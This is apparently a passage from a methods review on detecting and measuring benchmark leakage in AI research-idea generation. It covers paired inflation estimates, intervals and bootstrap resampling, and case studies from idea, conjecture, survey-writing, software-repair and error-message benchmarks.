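The easiest approach is to drop the items that a leakage check flagged and recalculate the scores. It is also the weakest, because the remaining items may be harder, more obscure or from different fields. INSPIRE separates clean briefs from flagged ones for this purpose, but Ding and colleagues published only combined scores.

Removing targets that may have leaked is better suited to checking whether a ranking changes. For example, Chen and colleagues found that their team of four models kept its lead on targets newer than the models' training cutoffs.

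Comparing a system's scores with those of a system that can't use the leak helps separate inflation from a change in difficulty. Suppose a search tool sometimes returns the target paper, and removing the affected items lowers the score by 8 points for a system with search and by 5 points for one without. The removed items were probably easier for both systems, so only the other 3 points look like inflation. This estimate assumes that the change in difficulty affects both scores equally.

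### Comparing systems and adding an interval

Measuring inflation in one system is not enough to judge a ranking. The quantity that matters is the difference between two systems' inflation:

(A with leak − A without) − (B with leak − B without).

In the example of A and B, this is 0.188 − 0.031 = 0.157. It should be calculated for each item and then averaged. Hard items tend to be hard in both versions and for both systems, so this pairing cancels much of the variation in difficulty.

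Suppose the benchmark has 200 items and the item-level values have a standard deviation of 0.4. The standard error is 0.4/√200 ≈ 0.028. The 95% interval runs from about 0.10 to 0.21, so the leak clearly helped A more than B.

Showing that the leak reversed their order requires two more intervals, one for A's lead with the leak and one for B's lead without it. If the standard deviation is again 0.4, the interval for A's lead of 0.057 runs from just above zero to 0.11, and the interval for B's lead of 0.10 runs from 0.04 to 0.16. Both exclude zero, so the reversal is just about established. With 100 items it wouldn't be, because the interval for A's lead would include zero.

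When each system is tested separately, a significant result for only one doesn't show that the leak affected only that system. For example, if A's inflation is 0.06 with an interval from 0.01 to 0.11, and B's is 0.04 with an interval from −0.01 to 0.09, there's little sign that they differ.

When scores are far from normally distributed, a bootstrap is safer than the formula. The builder draws 200 target papers at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and keeps all of a paper's scores together. The builder repeats this 10,000 times and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. If several items come from the same paper, the builder has to draw papers rather than items, because scores on those items are likely to rise and fall together.

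### Direct tests in idea generation

Few studies of idea generation directly test the effect of target-derived inputs. No published experiment appears to run several idea generators with and without a field taken from the target and report whether their ranking changes, though a few come close.

#### Supplying the limitation that later papers addressed

The clearest numbers come from *Where Research Ideation Begins* (Zhao, Cao and Ling, 2026). They gave Llama-3.1-70B a published paper and had it propose a follow-up idea. In some runs, they also gave it a limitation of that paper to work on. In the best-informed version, later papers had cited this limitation as their motivation and tried to overcome it, so the limitation came from the answer. The score measures how well the idea agrees with what those later papers did, averaged over 200 source papers.

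| Limitation supplied | Agreement with later papers |
|---|---|
| None | 0.302 |
| Written by a model without special training | 0.348 |
| Written by ActLim-8B, a model trained for the task | 0.480 |
| Taken from the later papers | 0.556 |

These runs differed only in the limitation supplied. The answer-derived limitation raised the score by 0.254, or 84%, over no limitation. Part of that gain comes from having any limitation to work on, since one written by an untrained model raised the score by 0.046. The answer-derived limitation raised it by a further 0.208.

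ActLim-8B is given only the source paper, but it learned from thousands of older examples which limitations researchers tend to pursue. The limitations it predicted produced 70% of the full gain. If a well-read researcher could predict as much, the extra information in the leaked limitation accounts for only 0.076 of that gain. The size of the inflation therefore depends on what one assumes a researcher would have known at the start, as does the definition of leakage. ActLim-8B's success may also come partly from recall, since Zhao and colleagues note that its base model's training data may overlap with the test papers.

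The experiment was designed to show that better limitations lead to better ideas. It used only one idea generator, so it can't show whether a leak would change a ranking. The four scores also have no uncertainty intervals. Still, a gain this large from one sentence suggests that a visible motivation could seriously distort a target-recovery score.

#### Removing hints from the background

For *MOOSE-Chem* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2024), chemistry doctoral students wrote an ordinary and a strict version of the research background for each of 51 papers. They added the strict version because an insightful research question can hint at the hypothesis, and a survey of existing methods may already contain most of it. When a model searched for the papers that had inspired each hypothesis, the top 4% of its choices included 83.7% of those papers with the strict background and 80.1% with the ordinary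 one.

Removing the hints evidently didn't make the search harder. But with so few papers, a difference of 3.6 points could easily be chance, and the test covers only the search for inspirations. A hint could matter much more when the model writes the hypothesis.

#### Adding the full paper

*IDRBench* (2025), a benchmark for interdisciplinary research, compares five models on 200 items, first giving them papers' titles and abstracts and then the full text. Four of the five models did worse with the full text. The changes in F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1, ranged from −0.072 to +0.016.

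According to the paper, the models had already memorised the full text, so seeing it again added nothing. But long inputs can also distract a model, and the experiment can't separate the two effects. The ranking still changed, with Llama 3.3 70B falling from first place (0.795) to a tie for third (0.723). A benchmark builder who adds or removes a long document needs a control of similar length before attributing such a change to leakage.

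#### Tracing the influence of one paper

Measuring retrieval leakage by rerunning every system without each suspect document can take a lot of computation. In *Tracing the Influence of Retrieved Literature on Scientific Ideation in LLMs*, Wang, Dutta Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) used a test that takes less. They removed one of the eight papers given to the model and measured how much this changed the model's probabilities for the words of a finished idea.

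In 39.5% of ideas, the same paper had the most influence on the motivation, core idea, approach and validation plan, so a single leaked document among eight could plausibly shape a whole proposal. The method requires access to the model's probabilities, and it measures influence on the text, which may not affect the score. The order of the papers also matters. Even after shuffling, the first paper received 21.7% to 34.5% of the measured influence, while an equal share would be 12.5%.

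An estimate of how much leakage inflates one model's scores may not hold for the next model. In their experiments, the average benefit of supplied literature for idea quality grew by about 0.25 points on a ten-point scale between the 2025 and 2026 versions of four model families, and the change differed greatly between families. The papers came from general searches, not from a target paper's bibliography, but the effect of a leaked paper could shift in the same way.

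### A high leakage rate with no measurable inflation

The closest study to a paired test of leakage comes from mathematics. *Which Mathematical Context Supports Target-Aligned Conjecture Generation?* (LaHue, Burr and colleagues, 2026) took 61 theorems from 12 papers and hid each theorem and its proof. A model received the surrounding material in six parts, such as definitions, the objects under study and the conditions they satisfy, and wrote a conjecture. A judge scored the conjecture from 0 to 1 for agreement with the hidden theorem.

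One of the six parts was a list of possible directions for a conjecture, written by the same model that later generated the conjectures. An audit found that 12 of these lists nearly stated the theorem and another 24 pointed strongly towards it, so by that measure 59% of the lists leaked.

LaHue and colleagues generated conjectures with all six parts, with each part removed, and with each part alone. The table shows some of the results.

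| Part | Agreement when removed | Change from 0.607 with all six | Agreement when supplied alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Possible directions | 0.641 | +0.034 (−0.038 to +0.107) | 0.266 |
| Objects under study | 0.575 | −0.031 (−0.105 to +0.042) | 0.457 |
| Conditions | 0.520 | −0.087 (−0.154 to −0.020) | 0.348 |

Removing the part with the 59% leakage rate raised the average score slightly. The interval is compatible with some inflation, but probably no more than about 0.04. If only the 36 flagged lists had inflated scores, the inflation would be at most 0.06 for each of them. The conditions had a larger effect, but it just missed statistical significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

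The other parts may have contained much of the same information. A separate audit flagged 58 of the 61 sets of material for possible hints, and the researchers kept them all after editing. Removing one part can't reveal a leak that the other parts repeat. Yet the list of directions was also the least useful part on its own, perhaps because a model without the definitions could not turn the directions into a precise statement.

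Opposite effects may also cancel out in the average. Removing the list lowered agreement by about 0.05 in two algebraic fields but raised it by 0.10 in combinatorics and 0.16 in statistics. These differences may be noise, since there are only three papers per field. Comparing the 36 flagged lists with the other 25 would be more informative.

These results also suggest roughly how many items a leakage test needs. The reported effect size implies a standard deviation of about 0.28 for the change per theorem. A builder would need about 250 independent items to have an 80% chance of detecting an inflation of 0.05 at the 5% level. Detecting a difference of 0.05 between two systems' inflation would take about 500 items if their errors are unrelated. LaHue and colleagues generated one conjecture per theorem in each condition, and averaging several would reduce the number of items needed.

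### Cases from outside idea generation

Other fields have better-documented examples of what happens to a comparison when researchers remove a leak.

#### Literature surveys: the ranking held

*SurveyLens* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 systems that write literature surveys. It compared each generated survey with a published one on the same topic. Some systems could find the published survey online, so the researchers flagged every output that cited it and then checked by hand whether those outputs had drawn on it substantially.

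The leakage rate was 1.0% for plain language models, 6.9% for specialised survey systems and 47.2% for deep research agents, which search the web at length. Almost all of the agents' leaks came from Gemini Deep Research, which had a rate of 85.9%, compared with 8.2% for Qwen Deep Research.

| Measure of similarity to the published survey | Research agents, all outputs | Research agents, leaks removed | Plain models | Survey systems |
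|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-to-one matching, with a penalty for repetition | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.10 |
| Average similarity to the closest passage | 0.32 | 0.35 | 0.36 | 0.26 |

The order of the three groups stayed the same on both measures. With a leakage rate of nearly half, the first measure fell by only 0.01 and the second rose.

The rise reflects a new mix of systems and topics as well as the removal of leaks. Before the removal, the two agents contributed about the same number of outputs. Afterwards, 104 outputs remained, 90 from Qwen and 14 from Gemini, and together they covered six of the ten disciplines.

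The agents' average rating for general quality also changes little, from 3.43 out of 5 before to 3.40 after, but this depends on how the scores are averaged. The 3.40 is the simple average of the two products' scores (3.15 for Qwen and 3.66 for Gemini), so Gemini's 14 outputs count as much as Qwen's 90. Weighting every output equally would give 3.22, and almost all of that fall would come from the change in the mix of products. The evidence for the order of the three groups is reasonable, but the evidence for Gemini's own place is thin, as Guo and colleagues acknowledge. Rerunning Gemini with the published surveys blocked would be a stronger test.

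#### Software repair: removal changed the sample

*Measurement-First Auditing of Agentic Leaderboards* (Yang, Qin and colleagues, 2026) examined SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software bugs. It compared how well models find the faulty file for 199 bugs in the benchmark and for 199 matched bugs from the same software projects that are not in the benchmark. Doing better on the benchmark bugs might be a sign of memorisation.

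Some bug reports give away the answer by naming the file that needs fixing. This happened in 31.7% of the benchmark's reports and 28.6% of the controls. Because the rates are similar, it looks more like a normal feature of bug reports than a serious flaw in the benchmark. Builders of idea benchmarks could make a similar comparison by running their leakage check on problem statements that researchers wrote before anyone had solved the problem.

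To remove the cue fairly, the researchers dropped every pair in which either report contained it. This removed 98 of the 199 pairs, and they dropped one more because both reports described the same bug. The remaining benchmark reports averaged 172 words, compared with 328 for those removed, and the share of pairs lost ranged from 27% in one project to 76% in another. The results therefore apply to a population with shorter benchmark reports and a different mix of projects.

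In the 100 remaining pairs, GPT-4.1 included a correct file among its three guesses for 71% of benchmark bugs and 61% of controls. Resampling the pairs gave an interval of −3 to 23 points for the gap. Resampling the ten projects first, and then the pairs within them, gave a wider interval of −13 to 33 points. Yang and colleagues conclude that their results don't establish inflation.

They also tried to measure how often models reproduced the accepted fix. Human reviewers identified five such responses across two models, but the automatic scorer detected only one of them. The researchers rightly drew no conclusions from the scorer's low counts. An idea benchmark would have the same problem if its judge often missed reworded copies of the target.

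#### Error messages: a leak nearly reversed the conclusion

*Self-Reflective APIs* (Canedo and Chethan, 2026) tested whether structured suggestions help AI agents recover when another program rejects their request. In one condition, the error message explains the problem in plain English. In the other, it also includes a structured suggestion with the exact correction.

In an early version of the experiment, the two conditions roughly tied, which would have led to the opposite of the final conclusion. The plain-English messages also contained the corrections, including brand names and exact amounts, so both groups of agents had the answer and the comparison could show little difference between them.

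Removing the corrections from the messages did not widen the gap as expected. The task descriptions also contained notes that the experimenters had written for themselves about what counted as success, such as which ingredient to use instead of coconut milk. After the removal of both leaks, the results were:

| Model | Plain English only | With structured suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 60.0% | 96.7% |
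| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 46.7% | 86.7% |
| GPT-4o mini | 50.0% | 63.3% |

Each figure is based on 30 attempts, and the difference for GPT-4o mini is not statistically significant. Canedo and Chethan don't report the scores from before the audit, so the inflation in each condition is unknown.

The same mistake could occur in an idea benchmark that tests whether literature search improves proposals. If the topic states most of the target's contribution, a system without search can score nearly as well as one with it, and search will look useless. A builder who finds and removes one leak should rerun the comparison and keep looking, because a second leak can still hide the difference between the two systems.
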